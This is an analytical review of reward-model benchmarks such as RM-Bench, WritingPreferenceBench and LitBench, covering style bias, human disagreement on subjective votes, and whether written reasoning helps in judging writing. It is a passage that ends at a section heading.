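RM-Bench deliberately varies the style of its answers. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, and nearly all of its answers come from GPT-4o. For the chat prompts, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a factual error into its own correct answer, and human annotators confirmed that the original was correct and the altered version was wrong. In one example, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the researchers added a closing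 clause to the wrong answer, its score rose to 4.66, which corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that people prefer it to the correct one.

Each answer has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). The benchmark compares every correct version with every wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
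|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In an easy pair the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in a hard pair the wrong answer does. A reward model that always scored the more elaborate answer higher, regardless of correctness, would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

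Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for correctness and s points for each step from concise to detailed to Markdown. If s is 0.3, it gets all nine comparisons right, because even two steps of style add less than 1 point. If s is 0.6, it scores a wrong answer in Markdown above a correct concise one, because the two steps add 1.2 points. If s is above 1, it gets all three hard pairs wrong.

Reward models with s at 0.3, 0 and −0.3 all score 100%, although the first favours elaborate answers, the second is indifferent and the third favours concise answers. If readers of these prompts like the detailed version best, the reward model that shares their preference scores no higher on RM-Bench, because every comparison includes a wrong answer. The data contain three correct answers to each prompt, which could make 3,981 pairs without a deliberate error in either answer, but the benchmark has no labels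 for which of them people prefer.

Two reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 had nearly equal overall scores, 64.9% for the Qwen2-based BTRM and 64.8% for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. BTRM scored 90.7% on easy pairs and 34.5% on hard ones, so it strongly favoured elaborate answers. SOLAR scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones, so it leaned towards plainer answers. A developer who saw only the overall scores would think the two models were equally good, but they would push a language model towards opposite styles.

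The case for treating style as a bias is strong when one answer is false, because formatting doesn't make up for misinforming the reader. Liu and colleagues found, across four reward models, that higher hard accuracy in chat was associated with trained language models whose results depended less on length and Markdown. The case is weaker when the error is small and the difference in detail is large. In the chat domain, concise correct answers average 40 tokens and wrong answers in Markdown average 489. Someone who asked for a full explanation might get more from the long answer despite its one mistake, but RM-Bench always counts that choice as an error.

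### The same models across benchmarks

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., July 2025) reports results for many reward models, including Skywork AI's own, on several benchmarks. To train its models, the company collected preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Human annotators verified some of the labels using search engines and language models, and language models then filtered or relabelled the rest, guided by the human labels. The company trained eight scalar reward models on the remaining 26 million pairs. An experimental version also used pairs that the filter had rejected, with their labels reversed.

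The table's last column gives accuracy on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues that includes votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench | Arena votes (PPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, experimental | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 83.4 | 79.8 |
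| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 54.8 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| INF-ORM Llama 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 54.0 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| Skywork v0.2 Llama 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 49.3 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
| OffsetBias Llama 8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 71.3 | 56.9 | 63.5 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o as LLM judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | – | 59.8 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as LLM judge | 84.2 | 64.7 | 74.5 | – | 64.8 | 67.3 |

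The top row has the highest scores among open reward models at that date, though later models may have scored higher. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored slightly higher, at 86.2%, but the gap is small given only 350 pairs. Most of these results come from the developer, but Malik and colleagues also list 84.1% for the standard 8B model on RewardBench 2.

RewardBench scores predict agreement with Arena voters well among similar models but badly across different kinds of model. Across the eight older open reward models in the Skywork comparison, the correlation between the two is about 0.91. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score lower on RewardBench than all eight, yet agree with Arena voters more often than any of them. The smallest Skywork-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 10 points lower than the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM on RewardBench but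 1 point higher on agreement with Arena voters.

One reason may be that the older models were too similar. Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that 16 of the 20 leading models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. They also report that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve.

By contrast, among the same eight older models, those less swayed by style on RM-Bench's hard pairs tended to agree less with Arena voters, with a correlation of about −0.62. A possible explanation is that these models had learned the voters' preference for longer answers, which LMSYS measured. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.15, so there may be no relationship.

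The Skywork-V2 models do well on both correctness and agreement with voters. Accuracy on hard pairs rises from 54.8% for the smallest model to 93.5% for the experimental 8B version, and agreement with voters rises from 65.3% to 79.8%. A reward model can therefore reject well-formatted errors and still predict people's votes. It might do this by giving style a small weight, enough to separate two correct answers but too little to outweigh a mistake.

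The standard Skywork-V2 8B model and its predecessor, v0.2, both build on Llama 3.1 and are the same size, but the newer model scores 3 points higher on RewardBench and 15 points higher on Arena votes. Much of that gain must come from the training data, which is evidence that the older scores of 59% to 64% were not the highest achievable. However, Skywork's public sources may have included Arena votes. If some of the test votes were also in the training data, part of the gain would come from memorization.

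### Seven reward models on subjective votes

PPE's votes cover every kind of request, including mathematics and coding, where voters may have preferred the right answer. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) kept only votes on creative or everyday requests that didn't call for technical accuracy. They tested seven ready-made reward models on two sets of these votes, with 980 and 793 pairs. They had trained their own model without the topics in one set and without the kinds of preference in the other.

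| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Held-out topics | Held-out preferences | Mean on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 68.7 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 66.9 |
| Skywork v0.2 Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, RB2 version | 68.2 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base, RB2 version | 64.9 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
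| Tulu 3 8B RM | 59.0 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 62.3 |

The scores span 25.1 points on RewardBench 2 but only 8.7 on the votes. Across all seven models, the two sets of scores correlate at about 0.82. A straight line fitted to the points has a slope of 0.33, so 10 more points on RewardBench 2 go with about 3 more on the votes.

The slope exaggerates the difference between the tests because RewardBench 2 mostly involves picking one answer out of four. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width, picking the right answer out of four 59.0% of the time is about as hard as picking it out of two 79% of the time, and 84.1% corresponds to about 93%. On the two-answer scale, the models span about 14 points on correctness and 9 on subjective votes. The conversion is rough because the benchmark's total averages six dissimilar domains, but it removes much of the apparent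 difference.

A more serious problem is that nearly all of the correlation comes from the difference between two groups of models. The three Skywork-V2 models average 67.5% on the votes, and the other four average 61.4%. Among those four, the correlation is about −0.28. Tulu 3 8B RM has the lowest RewardBench 2 score of all seven models, yet it matches Skywork v0.2 on the votes, even though Skywork v0.2 scores almost 13 points higher on the benchmark. When each model is compared only with others in its group, 10 more points on RewardBench 2 go with 0.3 more points on the votes.

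A sample of seven supports few firm conclusions. The correlation of 0.82 has a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.97, which assumes that the models are independent, although they come from two developers. The interval for the four models alone covers almost every possible correlation. These four models' mean accuracies on the votes are within 2.3 points of one another, about the margin of error of each, so their order could be due to chance.

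The table shows that a reward model can have a large lead on RewardBench 2 without agreeing any better with human judgements on subjective requests. It also shows that one training recipe produced models that are better at both. It can't show that learning to recognise correct answers makes a reward model better at judging subjective qualities, because Skywork's new data could have improved the two separately.

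### What the voters preferred

Jia and colleagues also examined the 10,794 subjective votes from which they drew their test sets. They had already removed non-English votes and those where the voter called both answers bad. Creative writing and literature was the largest category, with 1,979 votes. Voters picked a winner in 78.8% of cases and called a tie in the rest.

Two annotators then reread 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. With a sample of 50, the true share could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%, and it would be lower if the researchers had kept the votes that rejected both answers. Still, most of these voters were evidently choosing between two usable answers, unlike in the benchmarks where one answer is wrong. A reward model that excels at finding faults would often find none in these pairs.

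The researchers next tried to find out what the voters had wanted. They gave GPT-4o each prompt with its two answers and asked for criteria that could lead someone to prefer each answer. This produced 95,511 different criteria. About 52% concerned content, 26% style and 13% structure, and most of the rest concerned tone. These criteria are GPT-4o's guesses, which the voters never confirmed.

If people shared a taste, the criteria behind winning answers should differ from those behind losing ones. Jia and colleagues converted each criterion into a numerical representation of its meaning, used an algorithm to sort the criteria into two clusters, and checked whether the clusters matched the winners and losers. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, was 0.001. Manual inspection also showed no shared taste, since some voters favoured long, detailed answers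 and others short, direct ones.

This is good evidence that no single list of criteria explains the votes, but weaker evidence that the votes have no pattern. For two equal clusters, the index is roughly (2q − 1)², where q is the share of criteria that are in the matching cluster, so a 60% match would yield only 0.04. The algorithm also splits the criteria by their largest difference in meaning, which may be their subject rather than anything that separates winners from losers. Finally, preferences could depend on the request. If everyone wanted brevity in a text message and detail in a travel plan, "concise" and "detailed" would each appear among both winners and losers, even though all the voters agreed.

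Jia and colleagues conclude that there is no unified preference for subjective requests. Their data support the narrower claim that no preference holds across all such requests. Each pair received one vote, so the data can't show whether people disagree about the same request.

### Whether larger models learn subjective preferences better

In *WorldPM*, a study at Alibaba, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models judge taste better when they are larger and trained on more data. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes from users. The researchers measured the models' Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test.

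On adversarial tests, in which rejected answers contain planted errors or miss the question, the loss fell steadily with more data and larger models. On objective tests such as mathematics and coding, it fell consistently only for the 72-billion-parameter model. On subjective tests, it soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model was not clearly better than the 7-billion one. The subjective tests used Arena votes, the HelpSteer2 ratings and GPT-4's choices from another benchmark.

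A reward model's loss can rise without its agreement with people getting worse. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. A model that gives A a 70% chance of winning has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93, but both pick A and are right 70% of the time. A reward model that becomes more confident with training will therefore have a higher loss wherever people are divided, even if none of its choices change.

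The researchers attribute this result to style. Their models relied heavily on length early in training and less later. On Stack Exchange pairs where the longer answer won, accuracy was already 82% early on and stayed about level. Where the shorter answer won, it started at 57% and climbed slowly. Arena voters' preferences did not change, so the models diverged from them on length.

To check this, Wang and colleagues used a regression to predict the votes from the reward model's score plus length and formatting, much as LMSYS does for its leaderboard. The regression also rescales the scores, which corrects for overall overconfidence. Once the regression accounted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model outperformed the 7-billion one on the human-labelled tests. More training data still did not improve results, which the researchers leave as an open question. Results on HelpSteer2 hardly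 changed, perhaps because its annotators followed written guidelines.

The measured benefit of scale also depended on which judge rated the answers. In a best-of-N test, the reward models picked from 256 answers to each prompt, and an LLM judge rated the picks. One judge was instructed to value conciseness, and its ratings kept improving until the reward model had trained on about 10 million pairs. Another was instructed only to choose what people would prefer, and it favoured longer answers unless length was corrected for. Its ratings of the 72-billion-parameter model's picks peaked after 0.6 million pairs.

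Jia and colleagues go too far in citing *WorldPM* as evidence that reward models don't improve with scale on subjective tasks. Its flat curves show that more Stack Exchange votes, which are mostly on technical answers, don't teach a model what Arena voters like. Larger models did do better after further training on general preference data. With the largest of three such datasets, accuracy on Arena votes, adjusted for style, was 66.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 68.9% for the 72-billion one. The Skywork-V2 models also improved with size on unadjusted votes, from 65.3% for the 0.6-billion Qwen3 version to 70.6% for the 8-billion one.

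### The agreement ceiling or a failure to learn taste

The low, closely grouped scores on subjective votes have two possible explanations. Voters may disagree so much that no reward model could do much better, or reward models may have failed to learn preferences that voters share.

Disagreement alone can produce much of the grouping. Suppose each vote sides with the majority 75% of the time, which puts the agreement ceiling at 75%, and a reward model picks the majority's favourite with probability q. It then matches an individual vote with probability

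0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

With a ceiling of 75%, any difference in q between two models is halved in their scores on the votes. If the seven models picked the majority's favourite as often as they pick correct answers, q would range from about 0.79 to 0.93, and their scores on the votes would range from about 64% to 72%. The actual scores range from 60.0% to 68.7%. This is close to the predicted spread, so the spread isn't evidence that the models are bad at judging taste. The scores are a few points lower than predicted, which could mean that the models are worse at judging taste than correctness, or that the true ceiling is below 75%.

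Jia and colleagues favour the explanation that disagreement among people puts a ceiling on the accuracy a model can reach. They note that no model scored above 70%, compare this with earlier reports that human annotators agree 70% to 80% of the time, and infer that subjective preferences split roughly 70 to 30. These figures don't establish that split, because an agreement rate of 70% is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 70% to about 82%, and a rate of 80% with one from 80% to about 89%. The reported rates also come from other people judging other answers. A reward model's accuracy isn't enough to determine the split either, since a model would also score 70% if all readers agreed and it predicted their preference wrongly 30% of the time.

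The ceiling can't fully explain the four weaker models' results. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B matched 68.7% of the same votes, 6.6 points more than Skywork v0.2, and that gap is more than twice its margin of error. Unless the newer model's training data included some of these votes, the ceiling must be well above 62%, and the older model failed to predict preferences that could be learned.

Those preferences may have little to do with taste. Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. It matched 62.9% of PPE's Arena votes, about as many as a model trained on all of Stack Exchange. ArmoRM, an established general-purpose reward model, matched 60.2%. The mathematics model can't have learned much about tone or literary quality from its training votes. It had probably picked up general signs of a good answer, such as completeness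 and some length, and those seem to be enough for accuracy in the low sixties. PPE's votes include technical questions, so the same model might do worse on subjective ones.

Training directly on subjective votes didn't help much either. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on their training votes without stating any criteria. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 64.6% on the held-out topics but fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on the held-out kinds of preference. The researchers take this as a sign that the votes contain no simple shared pattern. However, the whole dataset had only about 10,800 votes, and the Skywork-V2 models, trained on millions of pairs, did better on both tests.

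The two explanations can be tested on pairs of texts where nearly everyone agrees which is better. If disagreement between people is all that limits the scores, a good reward model should be almost always right on these pairs and err mainly on pairs that divide people. If the model hasn't learned what readers value, it should make many errors even where people agree. The test needs several people to judge each pair, because a single vote can't show whether others would agree.

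## Benchmarks of writing labelled by human readers

WritingPreferenceBench comes close to showing whether reward models mispredict human preferences because readers disagree or because the models have failed to learn readers' taste. Trained annotators scored every text, and the benchmark keeps only pairs in which one text clearly outscored the other. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance Seed and the non-profit community M-A-P, introduced the benchmark in October 2025. They report that scalar reward models and LLM judges do barely better than chance on it, while a generative reward model that reasons in writing reaches 81.8% accuracy. They conclude that judging style may require written reasoning. On LitBench, a benchmark of amateur fiction labelled by Reddit votes, however, reasoning made a generative reward model worse.

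### How WritingPreferenceBench chose its pairs

Two creative-writing instructors drafted a short brief for each of 51 categories, which range from poems and fantasy stories to eulogies and product manuals. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the briefs into full requests, and both instructors reviewed every request until they agreed on it. One request was for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a storage cabinet, with faded stickers on its door. Twenty language models then answered each request five times. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers, those that contained serious grammatical errors or factual mistakes, or that ignored the request.

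Eleven annotators scored the rest, four of them in English and seven in Chinese. Each had passed a test of critiquing sample texts and taken eight hours of training, which included 50 practice texts and discussion of the disagreements. They used a scale from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Creative, stylish and good enough to publish |
| 2 | Competent and complete, but predictable |
| 1 | Formulaic or noticeably flawed |
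| 0 | Incoherent or off-topic |

A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least 1 point, and the texts had no other obvious difference, such as a large gap in length. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. In English, the chosen texts average 2.91 and the rejected texts 1.60, so a typical pair compares a publishable text with a competent or formulaic one.

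The annotators had clear preferences in these comparisons, so disagreement among readers is a less likely explanation for low accuracy. But the paper reports no agreement rate for the final scores, so the maximum agreement a model could be expected to reach is unknown.

### Scalar and generative reward models

The researchers tested seven reward models. The three generative ones all belong to the RM-R1 family, whose models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

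| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

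The headline figure for scalar models, 52.7%, is the mean of their eight scores, but the 81.8% it is compared with is the best score of one generative model in one language. The six generative scores average 64.6%, so the mean gap between the two kinds of model is about 12 points rather than 29.

Most of that gap comes from one model, RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B. Without it, the generative models average 58.1%, about a point less than RM-Mistral's 59.1% over both languages. The two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models both reason before they answer but score 25 points apart in English, so reasoning alone can't explain the better one's performance.

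RM-Mistral scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, far above the range of about 47.2% to 52.8% in which a model that guesses should score in 95% of tests. *Beyond Correctness* describes the scalar models as statistically indistinguishable from chance, which is wrong for RM-Mistral. Averaging its score with scores below 50% hides the result.

The choice of scalar models also lowers the average. NVIDIA built AceMath to score mathematical reasoning, so its poor results on writing are weak evidence about reward models trained on general preferences. The two Skywork models date from 2024, and the benchmark omits the company's stronger V2 models, which were released three months before it.

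### Errors and small samples in the published scores

AceMath and Skywork Gemma have English scores that match to one decimal place in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, functional documents (48.0% and 49.0%). AceMath is a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and Skywork Gemma is a 27-billion-parameter general one, so a copying error is much more likely than coincidence. If the Skywork row is wrong, there is no English evidence for the claim that a 27-billion-parameter scalar model does no better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

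Inconsistencies in the reported scores are also a reason to want the 81.8% repeated. The text gives the best generative score in Chinese as 64.5%, but the results table gives 73.3%. The discussion says that the top reward model across both languages reaches only 62.5%, which fits the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model rather than the one with the highest scores. Nearly all the scores for English scripts match a whole number of correct answers out of 23, but the winning model's 85.9% does not. These problems don't show that the high score is false, but an argument about architecture shouldn't rest on it until someone else has run the model.

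The researchers emphasize swings between genres, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry against 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly every Chinese poetry score is a multiple of one eleventh, so the genre apparently contains 11 pairs, of which AceMath got 2 right. A model that guesses would get 2 or fewer, or 9 or more, about 6.5% of the time, so one or two out of 21 guessing models would have scores this extreme. According to the paper, each category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but 51 categories would then need at least 2,040 pairs, and the benchmark has 1,800.

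On English scriptwriting, by contrast, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and their average was 32%. The category has only about 23 pairs, but random guessing would rarely produce even one score of 17%, and three judges scored that low. The judges apparently share a preference about scripts that the annotators did not have. This may be because the annotators' guidelines for scripts mentioned stage directions, sound effects and props, whereas the judges' instructions mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance.

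### Length and correctness remain in the labels

WritingPreferenceBench is meant to isolate taste by matching the two texts on correctness and length. The lengths don't match well:

| | Mean length | Standard deviation | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, chosen | 1,450 words | 1,802 | 962 |
| English, rejected | 840 words | 593 | 792 |
| Chinese, chosen | 1,874 words | 1,968 | 1,341 |
| Chinese, rejected | 1,458 words | 1,311 | 1,219 |

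*Beyond Correctness* interprets the wider spread of lengths among chosen texts as a sign that creative work varies in size. That may be so, but the spread also means that length carries information about the label. If lengths are roughly log-normal and the two texts in a pair are independent, always picking the longer English text would be right about 57% of the time. This crude estimate exceeds the English scores of three of the four scalar models. A reward model could therefore beat chance here without judging style at all, and one that penalises length could fall below chance even if it can judge style to some extent.

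The labels also reflect more than taste. The guidelines told annotators to check that a text met the requested word count, used correct grammar and reasoned consistently, and to check facts in non-fiction. Among the Chinese pairs, the median rejected text scored 1, the level for significant problems such as awkward wording, a rigid template or the wrong language. Some of these pairs probably compare a good text with a faulty one, which the benchmark was meant to exclude.

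### Newer judges on the same pairs

The researchers also ran 14 LLM judges, which averaged 53.9%. Doubao-1.5-Pro did best in English, at 68.7%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. The researchers don't mention showing the judges each pair again with the texts in the opposite order.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, covers research reports, scientific surveys and other long documents, and includes 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Accuracy is the average over the two orders, so a judge that picks the first text both times gets half credit for the pair. One can therefore calculate how often a judge agreed with the annotators on the pairs where its verdict did not depend on the order.

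| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where order decided the verdict | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |

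Judges can reach similar accuracies for opposite reasons. Kimi-K2.6 almost always makes the same choice when the texts swap places, but its preferences are largely unrelated to the annotators'. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually chooses by the order of the texts, but on the 100 or so pairs where it doesn't, it agrees with the annotators 72% of the time. Those pairs may be the easy ones, and with so few the margin of error is about 9 points. Still, running such a judge in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts would give a more reliable signal than keeping all its verdicts.

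These results make it unlikely that the low scores in *Beyond Correctness* were due only to older judges. None of the newer judges exceeds 64% accuracy, although each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. When Chen and colleagues gave the judges written criteria for assessing the writing, only GPT-5.2 improved, from 52.7% to 57.2%. The other judges stayed level or slipped slightly.

### Reddit votes as labels

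*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The benchmark contains 2,480 test pairs, with a separate training set of 43,827 pairs. All the stories are presumed to be human-written, whereas language models wrote every text in WritingPreferenceBench.

Vote counts depend heavily on when a story appeared, since earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the story with more votes was also the later one. They required at least 10 votes per story and a difference of at least 25% between the two vote counts. The more popular story was still the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it was the shorter one about as often as the longer one.

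This filtering mattered more for accuracy than the number of training pairs. The researchers trained a small scalar model on two larger, less filtered collections, of 395,000 and about a million pairs, and tested it on LitBench. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%. Without the length correction, it levelled off at 70%, and the model usually preferred the longer story. The filtered training set gave higher accuracy than either collection.

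| Model | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as LLM judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 as LLM judge | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as LLM judge | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judge | 73.1% |
| Scalar reward model, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative reward model, with reasoning, trained on LitBench | 72% |

The scalar model reached 78% agreement with only 8 billion parameters and no written reasoning. This shows that scalar models can learn a preference about fiction, and the agreement ceiling on these pairs must be at least 78%. The poor results of scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench therefore reflect what those models had learned rather than a limit on what a single score can represent.

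Reward models without this specialised training do worse. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public models on LitBench, and they scored between 57.4% and 69.8%. The best was UltraRM-13B, an old scalar model that gets only 53.1% on RewardBench 2. UniRRM-14B leads the six on RewardBench 2, with 72.7%, but gets 63.1% on LitBench. Here too, scores for correctness predicted scores for literary preference poorly, though six models are too few to show that the two abilities conflict.

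### What trained annotators and upvotes measure

WritingPreferenceBench's annotators scored how well each text met a professional standard they had been taught in an eight-hour course. Training and discussion make annotators more consistent, but also make it harder to say whose taste the labels represent. All the English scores came from just four people, so a reward model that disagrees with them might still agree with other experienced readers.

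Upvotes come from far more people, none of whom had instructions. However, each vote is a reaction to one story, and the voter may never have seen the other story in the pair. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that vote totals also depend on humour, social dynamics and the writer's reputation. *UniCreative* (2026), one of the later papers that use LitBench to test a reward model, wrongly calls the labels "expert-annotated".

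Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay. In one 50-word winner, a woman sings to thunderous applause and then starts washing her hair. A simple model using 32 features of the text predicted the votes with 61.2% accuracy, so the votes reflect more than popularity. Stories with characters' private thoughts and witty dialogue tended to win. The strongest single predictor was a sustained first-person viewpoint, which was associated with losing. That looks more like one forum's preference than a general rule about fiction.

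The best LitBench model predicts Reddit votes well but predicts other readers' judgements poorly. Fein and colleagues ran it on five existing tests of writing quality, most of which compare drafts with edited versions and consist largely of machine-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, which is close to guessing, and 66.8% on the fifth, which has 301 pairs.

A direct test with new readers gave a weak positive result. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. Between 10 and 13 crowd-workers then compared each pair, and they chose the story the reward model had scored higher 56.4% of the time. This is a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories, and it is uncertain because the votes are grouped, with about a dozen on each pair. The stories may have been too similar for readers to care, or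 the reward model may have learned differences that matter in human writing but not in GPT-4.1's.

Results can depend heavily on who wrote the texts. *StoryAlign* (2026) introduces StoryRMB, another benchmark of story preferences, and uses it to test a common method of scoring stories. The method picked the preferred story in 94% of pairs where language models wrote both stories, but in only 54% of pairs where a human wrote one and a model wrote the other. A high score on WritingPreferenceBench, where every text is machine-written, might therefore be a poor guide to how a reward model would score a human novelist's prose.

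For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), screenwriters compared 500 pairs of stories that differed in dialogue, pacing or plot coherence. They also wrote down their reasons, so researchers can check whether a generative reward model prefers the same story for the same reasons.

### Whether written reasoning helps in judging style

The apparently contradictory results on reasoning in *Beyond Correctness* and *LitBench* come from different comparisons. *Beyond Correctness* compared ready-made models that differ in their base model, training data and training method as well as in whether they reason. *LitBench* trained generative models on the same pairs with and without reasoning, which is a much better test of what reasoning contributes, and the models with reasoning scored 6 points lower.

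That result applies to one way of learning to reason, which is imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with the votes only 70.2% of the time. The model may have learned its preferences along with its arguments, since 72% is close to GPT-4.1's own accuracy. Li and colleagues found something similar with critiques written by people, mostly about general requests. Training on these critiques lowered accuracy on LitBench from 62.8% to 60.5% for a Qwen3 model and from 67.0% to 63.8% for a Gemma 3 model.

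The alternative is to reward a model for reaching the right verdict, whatever reasoning it uses. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several reasoned verdicts on each pair, and training makes those that end in the correct verdict more probable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares the two approaches on LitBench stories, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after training to imitate a larger model's reasoning and 83.2% after GRPO. At every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, models that reasoned were more accurate than models that gave only a verdict.

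That 83.2% isn't comparable with LitBench's 78%, because its labels come from a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict the votes, rather than from the votes themselves. The labelling model matches the votes 79% of the time, so a judge that agrees with it on 83.2% of pairs could agree with the votes on anything from 62% to 96%. If the judge's disagreements with the labelling model were unrelated to that model's errors, the figure would be about 69%. A model's verdicts are also more regular than people's, so they may be easier to learn. The models that only gave verdicts were trained differently, so comparing against them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

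GRPO doesn't reliably produce gains like that. Li and colleagues used it on a mixture of 60,000 preference pairs that included LitBench's training stories among many other sources, and accuracy on LitBench changed by less than a percentage point for both models. Training on the preference being tested probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies, as it did for the scalar model that reached 78%.

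Li and colleagues suggest why rewarding correct verdicts might teach poor reasoning. A wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer in a hard mathematics problem, but a guess between two texts is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever argument preceded it. The researchers trained another model to check whether each critique covered the points a person would raise, and rewarded critiques that did. For the Gemma model, this extra reward raised accuracy on LitBench from 67.2% to 69.6%. On general requests, it also cut the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 26% to 17%, as judged by GPT-5.5. However, DPO, a simpler method, reached 69.3% on LitBench, so better reasons made little difference to the verdicts on stories.

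The closest comparison for models with no special training is in LongJudgeBench, where turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised its accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench pairs from 61.6% to 63.9%. That is a difference of about six pairs out of 263, which could easily be chance. *Beyond Correctness* likewise found almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy among its LLM judges, so its own results for judges count against the idea that reasoning is what a model needs to judge style. There is much stronger support for training a model on the preferences of its intended readers, although it may then learn one audience's taste and judge poorly for another.

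## Controlled rewrites and probes of single qualities

Two stories that people have compared almost never differ in only one quality. In WritingPreferenceBench, for example, the preferred English texts are also about 600 words longer on average. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't separate length from other qualities, because the preferred text will still be the longer one about as often. Researchers who want to know what a reward model responds to therefore make their own pairs by changing one feature of an answer.

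### Why researchers rewrite each answer twice

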